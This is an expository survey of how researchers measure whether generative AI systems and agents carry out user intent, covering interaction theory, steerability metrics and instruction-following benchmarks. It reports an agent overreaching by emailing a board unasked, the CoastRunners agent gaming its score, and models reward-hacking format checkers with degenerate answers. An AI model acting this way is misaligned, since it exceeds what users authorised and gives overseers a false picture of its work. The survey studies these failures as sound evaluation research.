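# Measuring how faithfully generative systems carry out user intent

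## What it means to carry out a user's intent

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code and other material in response to requests, which people usually write in ordinary language. The best known are chatbots, but many systems can now also work as agents that open files, run programs and send messages on a user's behalf. In all these uses, the person describes a result and the system works out how to produce it. Two fields study how well the output matches what the person meant: human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers, and AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to.

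Intent here means what a particular user wants from a particular task, including what they did not say and may not yet have worked out.

### One request, three designs

Suppose a manager has an eight-page report on a warehouse project that is running late. She tells a system, "Cut this report to one page for the board." She wants the board to approve another €412,000, but she doesn't mention this in her request because it is on page six of the report. She also doesn't say that the page must give the exact figure, and she has not decided whether it should mention a dispute with a supplier.

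With *iterative steering*, she looks at each output and corrects it until it is acceptable. The first draft fits on a page, but half of it covers the history of the project and the request for money is missing. She asks for the decision at the top. In the second draft it is there, but the sum has become "about €400,000", which is a *side effect*, a change she did not ask for. She asks for the exact figure back. Reading the third draft, she decides that the supplier dispute sounds like an excuse and has the system drop it, a preference she formed only during the process.

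With *specification*, she writes down the requirements and limits before the system produces anything: one page, the decision first, figures exactly as in the original, and no engineering terms. The system meets all four, but the page still includes the supplier dispute because her list didn't mention it. She could hardly have listed it, since she had no view on the matter until she saw it on the page.

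With *delegation*, she hands the task to an agent with access to her files and mail. The agent shortens the report, saves the short version over the long one and emails it to the board's seven members. "For the board" can mean "suitable for the board" or "send it to the board", so her request was *underspecified*, meaning it left open a choice she cared about. If she meant to read the page first, the email is *overreach*, an action outside what she asked for or authorised, even if the page has no errors.

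Real products mix these designs, but the designs differ in when the user can say what she wants and in how much the system has done by the time she notices a misunderstanding.

### From issuing commands to stating outcomes

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. His *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) starts from a mismatch between what people care about and what machines let them adjust. Someone running a bath cares about temperature and total flow, but the two taps control hot water and cold water. The bather has to translate in both directions, and Norman called these translations gulfs. To cross the *gulf of execution*, from goals to machine, a person forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and performs it. To cross the *gulf of evaluation*, from machine back to goals, they perceive the machine's state, interpret it and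 compare it with what they wanted. Setting the goal brings the total to seven stages, though Norman warned that people skip, repeat and reorder them.

Norman gives an example similar to the board report. A person prints a draft letter and decides that it doesn't look right. The intention "improve the appearance of the letter" gives little hint of what to do, so the person settles on a narrower one, changing indented paragraphs to block paragraphs, which requires replacing one formatting code with another throughout the file. Intentions can also serve broader ones. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) describes switching on a lamp to read a cookbook, in order to cook, because one is hungry. The manager's single page is likewise a means to a board decision. A result can satisfy a narrow intention but not the broader one it serves, so anyone who measures fit has to say which level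 they are measuring.

In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen (2023) argues that generative systems cut out the middle of this chain. He divides the history of computing into three ways of giving orders. In batch processing, users submitted a complete workflow, often on punched cards, and often collected the output the next morning. From about 1964, they could issue one command at a time and see its effect before choosing the next, so they did not need a fully specified goal. With generative AI, they state the outcome and leave the steps to the system. Nielsen calls this "intent-based outcome specification" and says it completely reverses the locus of control.

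The word "first" is a little strong, because the database language SQL and the web language HTML have long let people describe a result without listing operations. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and derives three alignment objectives from the same shift. But SQL and HTML accept only what their grammar allows, while a chatbot accepts any sentence and has to fill in whatever the sentence leaves out.

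The gulf of execution is small for the manager, who only has to type one line. The gulf of evaluation probably widens, because she didn't cut the report herself and has to compare one page with eight to find out what was removed. Nielsen noted that users who don't know how a system produced a result can find it harder to correct. *Intent by Discovery*, a later essay by Nielsen, goes further and calls evaluation the bottleneck. That argument is based on design experience, and experiments can test it. Slow agents add another difficulty. Norman observed in 1986 that when a result arrives late, people may no longer remember the details of what they intended.

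### Six things a system could be faithful to

"Doing what the user wants" is ambiguous even when no machine is involved. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets. The table pairs each target with a version of the board report that would meet it.

| Target | The system does what… | A board report that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | Any single page, even all eight pages in tiny type |
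| Expressed intentions | the user means it to do | A readable page that asks for the €412,000 |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | A page that puts bad news last, as her past reports do |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | A page that mentions the supplier dispute, because the board has already heard of it |
| Interests | is objectively best for the user | A page that asks for less, because a refusal would hurt her career |
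| Values | is morally right, by the standards of the person or society | A page that discloses a safety fault she would rather omit |

The tiny-type version fits her instructions but is useless to her. Gabriel's example of this failure is an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

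Revealed preferences can be studied through records of behaviour, but Gabriel objects that many different sets of goals explain the same behaviour equally well. If the manager forwards the page without editing it, she may be satisfied with it, or she may not have time to change it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, partly because preferences can be misinformed. They can also be adaptive, meaning that people come to want less when they have learned to expect less.

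Gabriel does not think alignment should stop at intentions either. People's intentions can be mistaken or harmful, and he ends by favouring principles that combine several of the targets. A high score for fidelity to intent is therefore weak evidence that the system acted well, since a page that hides the safety fault exactly as the manager wished would also score high.

### Trying to do what the user wants

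The phrase "intent alignment" already has a meaning in AI safety research. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, and on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) he called this property intent alignment. The definition concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its user likes them counts as aligned under this definition, even if the user prefers oranges.

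By this standard, the agent that emailed the board too early may be perfectly aligned, provided it was trying to do what the manager wanted and misread her. Conversely, a system that aims only at a high rating could produce a page that suits her exactly. Measuring whether the result fits what she wanted is therefore different from finding out what the system is trying to do. Christiano had good reason to separate the two, since his concern was powerful systems with aims that conflict with humanity's, and an honest mistake is a different kind of danger. The distinction matters less to a manager with a board meeting. Fit is also easier to study. Christiano conceded that it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and that "what the operator wants" is even harder to pin down. Only the second difficulty arises when measuring fit. In what follows, *intent alignment* means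 the fit between what a system does and what the individual user intends.

Output can fail to match a user's intent for different reasons. If the text runs to a page and a quarter because the system cannot judge length, the system lacks an ability. If the page omits the request for money because the system treated the project's history as the main point, it misunderstood the intent. If the manager wrote "send nothing until I have read it" and the agent sent the email anyway, it disregarded an explicit instruction. One rough check is to spell out the whole intent and run the task again. If the result improves, this suggests the system had misunderstood the intent. If the same error recurs, this suggests it lacks the ability. Disregard is harder to diagnose, because an agent that appears to ignore an early instruction during a long job may have lost track of it.

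### Control and the sense of control

The manager can lose control as well as fit. *Control* is her actual ability to foresee, change, stop or undo what the system does, and she can have control without fit or fit without control. The agent might produce exactly the right page even though she could have done nothing about a wrong one, or she might keep full control through thirty rounds of steering and still dislike the page.

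How much control the manager has depends on the action. If the system keeps old versions, she can restore the eight-page report. She cannot recall the email, and Nielsen makes the same point about agents that send messages or book tickets. Nielsen proposes that a usable statement of intent has three parts: the outcome, the constraints, and a "delegation boundary" that defines what the system may do. The manager's sentence contained an outcome and one constraint, but no delegation boundary.

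The *sense of control* is how much control users feel they have, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, an early essay on software agents, Norman (1997) asked for both a technical structure that guarantees that everything is under control and reassurance for the user that it is. Norman wanted this reassurance to rest on users' actual ability to find out what an agent did, withhold permission for expensive actions, trace the agent's steps back, and undo them.

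Psychologists study the sense of agency, which Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, define as the experience of controlling one's own body and the external environment. According to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, this experience depends on context, timing and expectations, so people can feel in control when they are not, or fail to feel in control when they are the main cause of what happens.

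Estimates of the discrepancy have shrunk. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy et al., 2025) tested this again with 762 adults from a probability sample of the US population. Participants browsed a Twitter feed with no setting, a working setting, or a "popularity" slider that just shuffled the posts. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, much less than the earlier study had reported, and only among people who used it. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

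The later estimate deserves more weight because the experiment also tested rival explanations, such as people enjoying a more random feed. Both studies concern feeds, where users can hardly check whether a slider did anything, but readers of a one-page report have more evidence to judge by. Still, even a small effect is a reason to compare how much control users report having with what they could have changed or stopped.

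### Why intent is hard to measure

To score the manager's page, a tester has to know what she wanted. Norman located goals in the person's mind, which a tester cannot observe. Her prompt is a poor substitute for her goals. In *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping*, Nielsen writes that "a prompt is not intent" but a first rough attempt to put intent into words, and that it omits the trade-offs, the user's tolerance for risk and their standards for judging success. A tester who scores the page against the prompt alone measures only how well the system followed instructions.

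Interviewing her beforehand would help, up to a point. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and distinguish three conditions that a missing detail can be in:

- An *underconstrained* detail is one where any reasonable choice will do, like the typeface of the board report.
- An *underexpressed* detail has a definite answer that the user has not conveyed, like the exact €412,000.
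- An *indeterminate* detail has no answer yet, although the user is not indifferent. Shown some alternatives, she would accept some and reject others, and would form her preference in the process. The supplier dispute was like this.

A fair test ignores the typeface and uses the interview to learn the figure. The interview cannot reveal the manager's intent about the dispute, because the manager had none before the first draft, so no answer key made in advance could include it. A review of system designs cannot show how common such details are in everyday requests.

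Users' intent also changes once they see a result. Norman remarked that comparing an outcome with one's goals often produces new goals. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) measures this by comparing people's prompts with the intention they had stated beforehand. Most prompts stayed in line with that intention, but in 27% to 38% of conversations, depending on the experimental group, more than half of the prompts departed from it, usually starting with the second prompt, right after the first answer. These figures cannot distinguish people who changed their minds from people who had described their intention badly at the start. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) therefore treats miscommunication and changing intent as a joint problem.

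The timing of the measurement therefore matters. A statement of intent recorded before the task is free of the system's influence but may be out of date by the second draft. A rating given afterwards reflects what the manager has come to want, including anything she wants only because a draft suggested it. Researchers have not settled on an instrument for either. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found no standardised measure of alignment with user intentions in open-ended tasks, so it used its own questionnaire and also counted how many rounds each participant needed to get a satisfactory image. The count is ambiguous too, because someone who stops after two rounds may have got what they wanted or may have settled for what they got.

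## Theories of where intent is lost between user and system

Suppose a tester finds that the one-page report poorly matches the manager's intent. The manager may not have worked out what she wanted before typing, or she may have worded it badly. The system may have misread her or done the task the wrong way. She may also have approved the page without noticing what was missing. These faults need different fixes, and two theories from human-computer interaction help tell them apart. The theory of envisioning focuses on the user's thinking, while the theory of interactive alignment focuses on the exchange between user and system.

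### The gulf of envisioning

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that Norman's seven stages include forming an intention, but most later work on interfaces took that stage for granted. This did little harm with conventional software. A designer doesn't need to know why someone clicks the Bold button, having already decided what the program can do and given each function a control. A chatbot offers an empty text box, so the user has to turn a goal into something definite enough to type while guessing how the system will interpret it. Subramonyam and colleagues use the term *gulf of envisioning* for the distance between a first intention and a prompt that would get a good result.

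Their example is a request for a retirement toast. The prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" states only a goal. A fuller prompt would specify that Taylor is the user's best friend and that the toast should be funny, last about five minutes, and mention golf. People writing a toast themselves settle these details as they write, but people requesting one have to settle them in advance, by imagining how they would write it, or leave them to the system.

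The gulf has three parts. The paper describes one of them, the *capability gap*, both as users not knowing which of their goals the system can accomplish and as users not being able to say how the task should be done. For example, cutting two pages to one means choosing what to put first and which details to drop, and people often discover such choices only by making them. The two versions of the gap need separate measurements. For the first, a researcher could ask users to predict which of their requirements the system will meet and count the wrong predictions. For the second, the researcher could ask users to list the choices a task involves, show them alternatives later, and count the choices they turned out to care about but had not listed, such as the manager's supplier dispute.

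The *instruction gap* is the difficulty of putting an intention into words that produce the intended result. According to Subramonyam and colleagues, this is hard partly because small changes in wording can alter a language model's output a lot, even when a person would understand the request the same way. They made this observation in early 2024, and newer models may be less sensitive. To measure the gap, a researcher could interview the user at length and then run the task twice, once with the user's own prompt and once with a prompt containing everything from the interview. The difference in how well the two outputs match what the user wanted is an estimate of the loss. Trying several wordings of the same content would separate the effect of wording from the effect of leaving information out.

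The *intentionality gap* appears when the user sees the result. Users who skipped the planning have no standard of their own for judging the output, so they struggle to say whether the system could do better. This differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which concerns unclear feedback from the machine. If the manager has never thought about what the board needs, she can read her page easily and still not know whether it is good. An experiment could give all participants the same brief and the same flawed page, and ask half of them to outline their own version before seeing the page. If those participants catch more of the flaws, the difference estimates how much planning helps people evaluate the output.

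All of these measurements are inferences from the definitions. Subramonyam and colleagues derived the gaps from cognitive science and an analysis of existing interfaces, and left testing to later work. They cite an early study in which artists who handled and rearranged objects before drawing a still life produced pictures that experts judged more original. But the artists drew the pictures themselves, so the study doesn't show that planning improves a prompt. Subramonyam and colleagues also concede that such careful thinking may be rare, since much everyday writing is routine. A later questionnaire based on the three gaps measures how wide users feel the gaps are, which may differ from their actual width.

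### Agreeing on the result, the method and the check

Terry and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a programming assistant to "Write a TODO app" without specifying a programming language, a platform or any features. *Specification alignment* means agreeing on what to produce. The assistant might reply that it will write an app in JavaScript and HTML in which users can add and delete items, and the user can then say that she also needs due dates. *Process alignment* means agreeing on how to produce it, so the assistant describes the libraries and coding style it will use. *Evaluation alignment* means helping the user check the result against her requirements, for instance by running the app in an isolated environment or adding comments to the code.

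Each objective has a corresponding gulf. The Specification Gulf replaces part of Norman's gulf of execution, and the Validation Gulf corresponds most closely to his gulf of evaluation. The Process Gulf is the main addition. It exists because a system may reach a result in a way no person would, as when an image generator starts from random noise. It spans both of Norman's gulfs, since a user may want to direct the steps beforehand and inspect them afterwards to make sense of the output.

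The Specification Gulf overlaps with the instruction gap, but it also covers clear requests that the system misinterprets. The Validation Gulf and the intentionality gap are easier to tell apart. Running a to-do app shows whether it works, but that does little to help someone who has never thought about what they want the app for.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes formulas for quantities similar to these gulfs, though pairing the two is again an inference. Its measure of task alignment scores the similarity between the specification the user has in mind and the one the agent has inferred. The assistant's reply about JavaScript gives a tester something to compare. The suggested similarity scores are crude, though. Word overlap, for example, would rate "email the board after I approve the page" and "email the board before I approve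 the page" as nearly identical. A system may also state one interpretation and act on another. A tester would do better to go through the interpretation point by point and then compare the actions with it.

The comparison also separates misunderstanding from lack of ability, which a single output score would combine. Terry and colleagues give the example of a photorealistic image that omits requested details, which shows that a highly capable system can still understand a request poorly.

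The corresponding formula for the Validation Gulf is the rate at which users judge outputs correctly. This works for code and for the exact €412,000, but not for the supplier dispute, where no correct verdict could be set in advance.

Measuring the Process Gulf requires two observations: whether users can correctly say what the system did, and whether its process changes when they intervene. Users don't always need access to the real process. They can sometimes work through a stand-in, which Terry and colleagues call a *surrogate process*. Their example is a spreadsheet tool that turns the code it has generated into plain step-by-step descriptions. The user edits the descriptions, and the tool regenerates the code from them. A tester would have to check that editing the stand-in changes the result in the way the user expects.

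Agreement can come before, during or after the system acts. When mistakes are easy to fix, drafting and correcting is often quicker than discussing the request. When an action is costly, unsafe or irreversible, Terry and colleagues argue that users should be able to check the system's interpretation first. By that rule, the manager's agent could draft the page without asking her, but it should have confirmed what "for the board" meant before sending the email.

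### Which designs widen or narrow the gaps

Neither theory directly compares iterative steering, specification and delegation, although Subramonyam and colleagues do weigh planning in advance against repeated correction. The table is therefore inferred from the definitions.

| Where intent is lost | Iterative steering | Specification | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Narrows it: drafts reveal choices the user had not considered | Leaves much of it: users can list only the choices they think of | Widens it: the agent makes more of the choices unseen |
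| Instruction gap and Specification Gulf | Narrows them over several rounds | Narrows them at the start, especially if the system restates the request | Widens them if the agent acts before stating its interpretation |
| Process Gulf | Little effect: the user corrects results and not steps | Narrows it only if the requirements cover methods and permissions | Widens it, unless the agent exposes its steps |
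| Intentionality gap | Can widen it: the first draft may become the standard | Narrows it: writing requirements forces some planning | Widens it: the user can hand over a bare goal |
| Validation Gulf | Narrows it if each change is small and visible | Narrows it: the requirements double as a checklist | Widens it: the user has to check many actions at once |

The entry for iterative steering and the intentionality gap is the most open to dispute. People who see an early solution tend to fixate on it and make local improvements, and Subramonyam and colleagues suspect that people with the least developed intentions do this most. Yet the manager needed a draft to discover that she wanted the supplier dispute left out, so a draft can reveal a preference as well as create one. An experiment could distinguish these effects by giving different first drafts to people with similar starting intentions.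 If their final pages are similar, the drafts probably helped them find what they wanted, but if each final page still resembles its first draft, the drafts probably shaped what they came to accept.

The delegation column depends heavily on the product, and delegation doesn't have to leave the Process Gulf wide. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that pauses to show its steps and lets users edit one step without rerunning the whole task. Participants felt more in control with PISTA than with an ordinary agent, which many hesitated to ask for corrections because they feared it would redo everything and break the spreadsheet. Their ratings measure how much control they felt, but being able to edit a single step also gives users more actual control.

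### Steerability as a response to intervention

*Steerability*, in the broad sense, is how closely a user with a goal can bring a system to an output that meets it. Wang and colleagues propose a narrower definition for agents, based on what happens after the user steps in. They treat a run as a sequence of small actions grouped into longer segments. Each segment has a *control point*, such as a request for confirmation or a choice between two routes. The user intervenes at a control point and the agent continues. The tester then compares the agent's new course, τ′, with a reference course, τ\*, which contains the change the user wanted:

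response steerability = average of similarity(τ′, τ\*), taken over control points and interventions

Suppose the manager's agent pauses before sending an email to the seven board members, and she tells it to leave the page in her drafts folder. In the reference course, the agent saves the page there and sends nothing. If the agent saves the page but also sends the email, a test that checks only the folder would pass it, but comparing the agent's actions with the reference course would show that the email was sent.

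This definition requires someone to write the reference course, and it penalizes an agent that takes a different but acceptable route. It also can't test an agent that never pauses, because such an agent has no control points. Wang and colleagues therefore add *structural steerability*, which compares the agent's control points with those in an expert's demonstration. An agent that sends email without asking would do badly on this measure. Neither measure covers stopping or undoing unless the tester includes such interventions, so a high score is only partial evidence of control.

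*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adapts 165 web tasks so that a message arrives partway through, by default after 60% of the steps in an uninterrupted run. The message adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail. The study counts how many tasks the agent completes within a given number of further actions, with and without the message. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 tasks, against 22 without the message. Most of the adaptation took place within about ten actions.

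In the comparison runs, agents that never received the message still did fairly well when it only withdrew a detail, so a raw success rate would have overstated the intervention's effect. But the test scores only the final state, so it can miss side effects along the way. The interruptions are also simulated, and none of them asks the agent to stop or to undo its work.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) measures how much an inserted message changes an agent's task score. The procedure replays a recorded run up to a chosen step, inserts the message, lets the agent finish, and subtracts the original score from the new one. In runs that had already succeeded, the score could only stay the same or fall. In the reported tests with the Gemma model, the average score for these runs fell with every steering method, though automated methods, not users, chose the messages.

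These two kinds of measurement can conflict. If a user gives a mistaken correction and the agent follows it, response steerability is high but the task score drops. Control depends only on whether the agent complied, while fit also depends on whether the correction reflected what the user wanted. A tester who reports only the change in score could wrongly conclude that the agent is poorly steerable.

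### What a test of the model alone can show

Most published scores describe a model, not the product around it. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) object to drawing conclusions about use from such scores. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the *scaffolding* around it (its instructions, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context, including who uses the system and who oversees it. They imagine two medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction at once, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. No test of the model alone can reveal this difference, because both assistants use the same model.

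They distinguish four levels of evidence: the model's trained properties, its responses to fixed inputs, its conduct in an interaction, and the whole system in use. They argue that a claim about one level should rest on evidence from that level. The logic is hard to fault, but data are needed to show how much S and C matter. If S and C changed behaviour only slightly, a model's score would still be a good guide.

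In the first of their two studies, two coders examined 16 benchmarks. None scored whether a system helps users check its output, and only one came close to scoring whether users can steer the process. The sample is small. The rubric also draws on the three objectives of Terry and colleagues, so a rubric from another tradition would have exposed other omissions. The interruption test by Zou and colleagues, which was not in the sample, does score a response to intervention.

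The second study tested three models under four sets of instructions, producing 180 conversations. One set, which told the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and to suggest ways of checking the answer, affected the models differently. Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users verify rose from 0.42 to 2.00, the top of the scale, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.50, down from 1.25 with no special instructions, but each average covers only 12 conversations, so that drop could be chance.

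This supports the argument less directly than it appears to. The instructions asked for the same features that the coders then counted, and no users took part, so nobody knows whether users would have checked the answers better. A tester could also find the differences by running each model under the same instructions, which would be a better test of models. The results also contradict Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposed rule that evidence from a lower level sets an upper bound on claims about a higher one. Claude's score under plain conditions was not an upper bound, because one change of instructions raised it to the maximum.

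*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it involved real people. It compared each model's accuracy alone on 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam for language models with the accuracy of people who used the model to answer the same questions. Participants knew the question and wanted the right answer, so they had little trouble forming an intention. Their intent could still be lost in how they phrased the question and how they judged the reply.

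When the models had to answer with a single letter, as many published tests require, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models answer freely cut the difference to 10 points. Across individual questions, the correlation between model accuracy and user accuracy was about 0.45, compared with at least 0.88 if both had come from the same distribution. People left out parts of the questions, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes.

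The model-only scores still predicted which model would do better with users, but they greatly overstated the difference. GPT-4o led Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points when each answered alone, by 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 when people first tried the question themselves. A small lead on a model test may therefore disappear in use. Both models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

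A similar pattern appears in medical advice, a setting closer to ordinary use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them a language model or another source of help. Language models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams. But in 30 cases examined closely, participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes misled them (summarised by Nature Asia, 2026). Existing benchmarks and simulated conversations had not predicted these problems.

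Even a test of finished work can miss choices that matter to the user. Wang and colleagues used two AI judges to compare programming agents' solutions that had passed every automated test with a human reference solution. Both judges found a difference in behaviour in 57% of the solutions, and more than 10% contained unrelated changes, which may be side effects. A difference need not be an error, because the task descriptions left many choices open, but a particular user may care how those choices are made.

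The manager could test the model to learn whether it keeps figures exact when it shortens a report, and how it compares with other models at this. She could not learn from that test whether her product keeps old versions, asks before sending email or has access to the board's addresses. The product may also work despite a weak result, since a tool that measures page length can make up for a model that judges length badly.

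### Places without amounts

The theories give no unit for measuring the width of a "gulf" and no estimate of how much intent users lose at each point. A single failure can also belong to several gaps. The manager's first draft lacked the request for money because she had not mentioned it, and also because the system never stated its interpretation of the main point. If she had approved that draft, the Validation Gulf would also have contributed.

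An experiment could first supply the full intent, then add a stated interpretation, then add a checklist for the final review, measuring the gain from each step. The gains would probably not add up to a fixed total, because a checklist helps more after a poor prompt than after a good one. Chang and colleagues report a figure, but it covers the whole exchange and combines what people left out with what they misjudged.

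Zero loss is probably the wrong standard. Terry and colleagues think that all three of their gulfs may be impossible to close fully for sufficiently advanced systems, because such a system could not tell users everything it can do and users could not check work beyond their own expertise. Estimating the losses requires records of what people intended, how they judged the results and when they intervened. Wang and colleagues note that open research on programming agents does not yet have such records at scale.

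## Automated tests with stated, hidden and changing goals

Automated tests avoid the shortage of records by inventing the user's intent. A designer decides what a fictional user wants, puts some or all of it into a request, and has a program or another model compare the result with what the user wanted. This is cheap, and anyone can rerun the test when a new model comes out. But a score means little unless the invented intent resembles something a person would want.

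### Requirements that a program can check

The simplest tests use only requirements that a few lines of code can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. IFEval, which Google researchers released in 2023, has 541 prompts, each with one to three requirements drawn from 25 types. It tests specification under easy conditions, because the user has stated every requirement. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplexIF* that leading models now score close to 100%, so IFEval can no longer distinguish between them.

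Those high scores depend partly on models' familiarity with the requirements being tested. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types of requirement, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of requirements and were worse at meeting unfamiliar ones.

ComplexIF spreads up to three IFBench requirements over a conversation with four to ten user messages, and a model passes only if its final reply meets all of them. The 14 models tested passed an average of 25.1% of the 1,245 tasks, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4%. The comparison leaves out the current leaders, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better. Most of the difficulty came from the number of requirements. With three, most models passed about a third as often as with one. Conversation length had no detectable effect, and models broke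 early requirements no more often than recent ones, so they apparently had trouble combining requirements rather than remembering them.

It is less clear how this relates to intent. Xu and colleagues took real requests, removed any format the users had asked for, and added requirements sampled from a list, so probably nobody ever wanted those combinations. Most such tests also apply each requirement to the whole answer, whereas people often want something in only one place. *LIFT* (2026) adds requirements that apply to part of an answer, and requirements about content. However, checking the output cannot show whether an agent followed instructions about method. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example "read each file individually", which leaves no trace in the finished text.

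A worse problem is that the checker doesn't test whether the response answers the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request on its own and got an explanation that three model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When they added that the answer must contain exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This passed the check, but the judges rated it 2.00. Leading models with higher IFBench scores tended to get lower ratings for answering the request, although all of them answered well without the extra requirement. Artificial Analysis, a company whose model comparisons are widely read, uses only the IFBench pass rate to measure instruction following.

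Training on the checker makes this worse. Yoon and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, on five configurations of small models. With the checker as the reward, the average pass score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100 while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x with requirements c, the best response y maximises

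log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The checker stands in for the first term, whether the response meets the requirements. The reward ignores the second term, which is roughly how plausible the response is as an answer to the request. Rewarding plausibility directly produced repetitive text, because such text is very predictable to a language model. Yoon and colleagues therefore added a small bonus only when plausibility fell between that of two reference answers from the untrained model, one written with the requirements and one without. The pass score then rose less, to 34.6, but quality held at 4.59. The first result, without the bonus, shows that a model can climb a leaderboard while getting worse at what people ask it to do.

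### Measuring the distance from a goal

Pass or fail also hides how far a result misses and what else changed along the way. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure both. (This is a different Chang from the one behind ChatBench.) They treat each text as a point in a *goal-space* whose dimensions are measurable properties, each scaled from 0 to 1. Write z₀ for the source text, z\* for the user's goal and ẑ for the system's output. Then:

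- **Steering error** = ‖z\* − ẑ‖, the straight-line distance between the output and the goal.
- **Miscalibration** = the part of that gap lying along the requested direction, divided by ‖z\* − z₀‖, the size of the change requested.
- **Orthogonality** = the part of the gap at right angles to the requested direction, divided by ‖ẑ − z₀‖, the size of the change made.

Miscalibration captures doing too much or too little of what the user asked. Orthogonality captures side effects.

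For example, a text scored on reading difficulty and length starts at (0.3, 0.5). The user wants it harder to read but the same length, so the goal is (0.7, 0.5). The system returns a text at (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.1 below the goal on difficulty and 0.3 above it on length, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32. The user requested a change of 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The system moved the text by √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so the orthogonality is 0.3 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.71.

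Two other outputs for the same request show why nobody should quote one of these numbers alone.

| Output | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8): harder, but much longer | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| (0.35, 0.55): hardly changed | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| (0.3, 0.5): a copy of the source | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first two have the same orthogonality although the unwanted change in length is six times as large in the first. The copy has no side effects at all because it does nothing. (Its orthogonality is strictly zero divided by zero, which has to count as zero here.)

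The main experiment used fixed formulas to measure four dimensions of a text: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Errors therefore could not come from an unreliable judge. Chang and colleagues took 64 source texts, including news, novels and social media posts, and set 32 goals for each. Every goal required changes to three dimensions and none to the fourth. Prompts described the changes with words such as "slightly" and "much", and the scoring used equally coarse steps to avoid penalizing models for vague prompts.

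Side effects were large in every model family. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for random guessing, and a median orthogonality of 0.718. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but their side effects were barely smaller. Part of the reason is that models tend to change separate properties together. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted both properties to move in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions.

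Of the remedies, more detailed prompts improved calibration but left side effects severe, even when the prompt told the model to change nothing else. Generating several versions and keeping the one closest to the goal worked better, though each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The best of four attempts by the small Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did. Later experiments with people directly measure this difference between what a model can produce and what a user can get from it.

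Reinforcement learning on a simpler version with two dimensions cut the small model's mean steering error from 0.300 to 0.119. Side effects didn't improve, as mean orthogonality went from 0.147 to 0.160. However, the starting figure of 0.147 is misleadingly low because the untrained model copied the source unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which the trained model stopped doing. Rewarding only low orthogonality reduced mean orthogonality to 0.025 but raised miscalibration to 1.463, worse than leaving the text unchanged.

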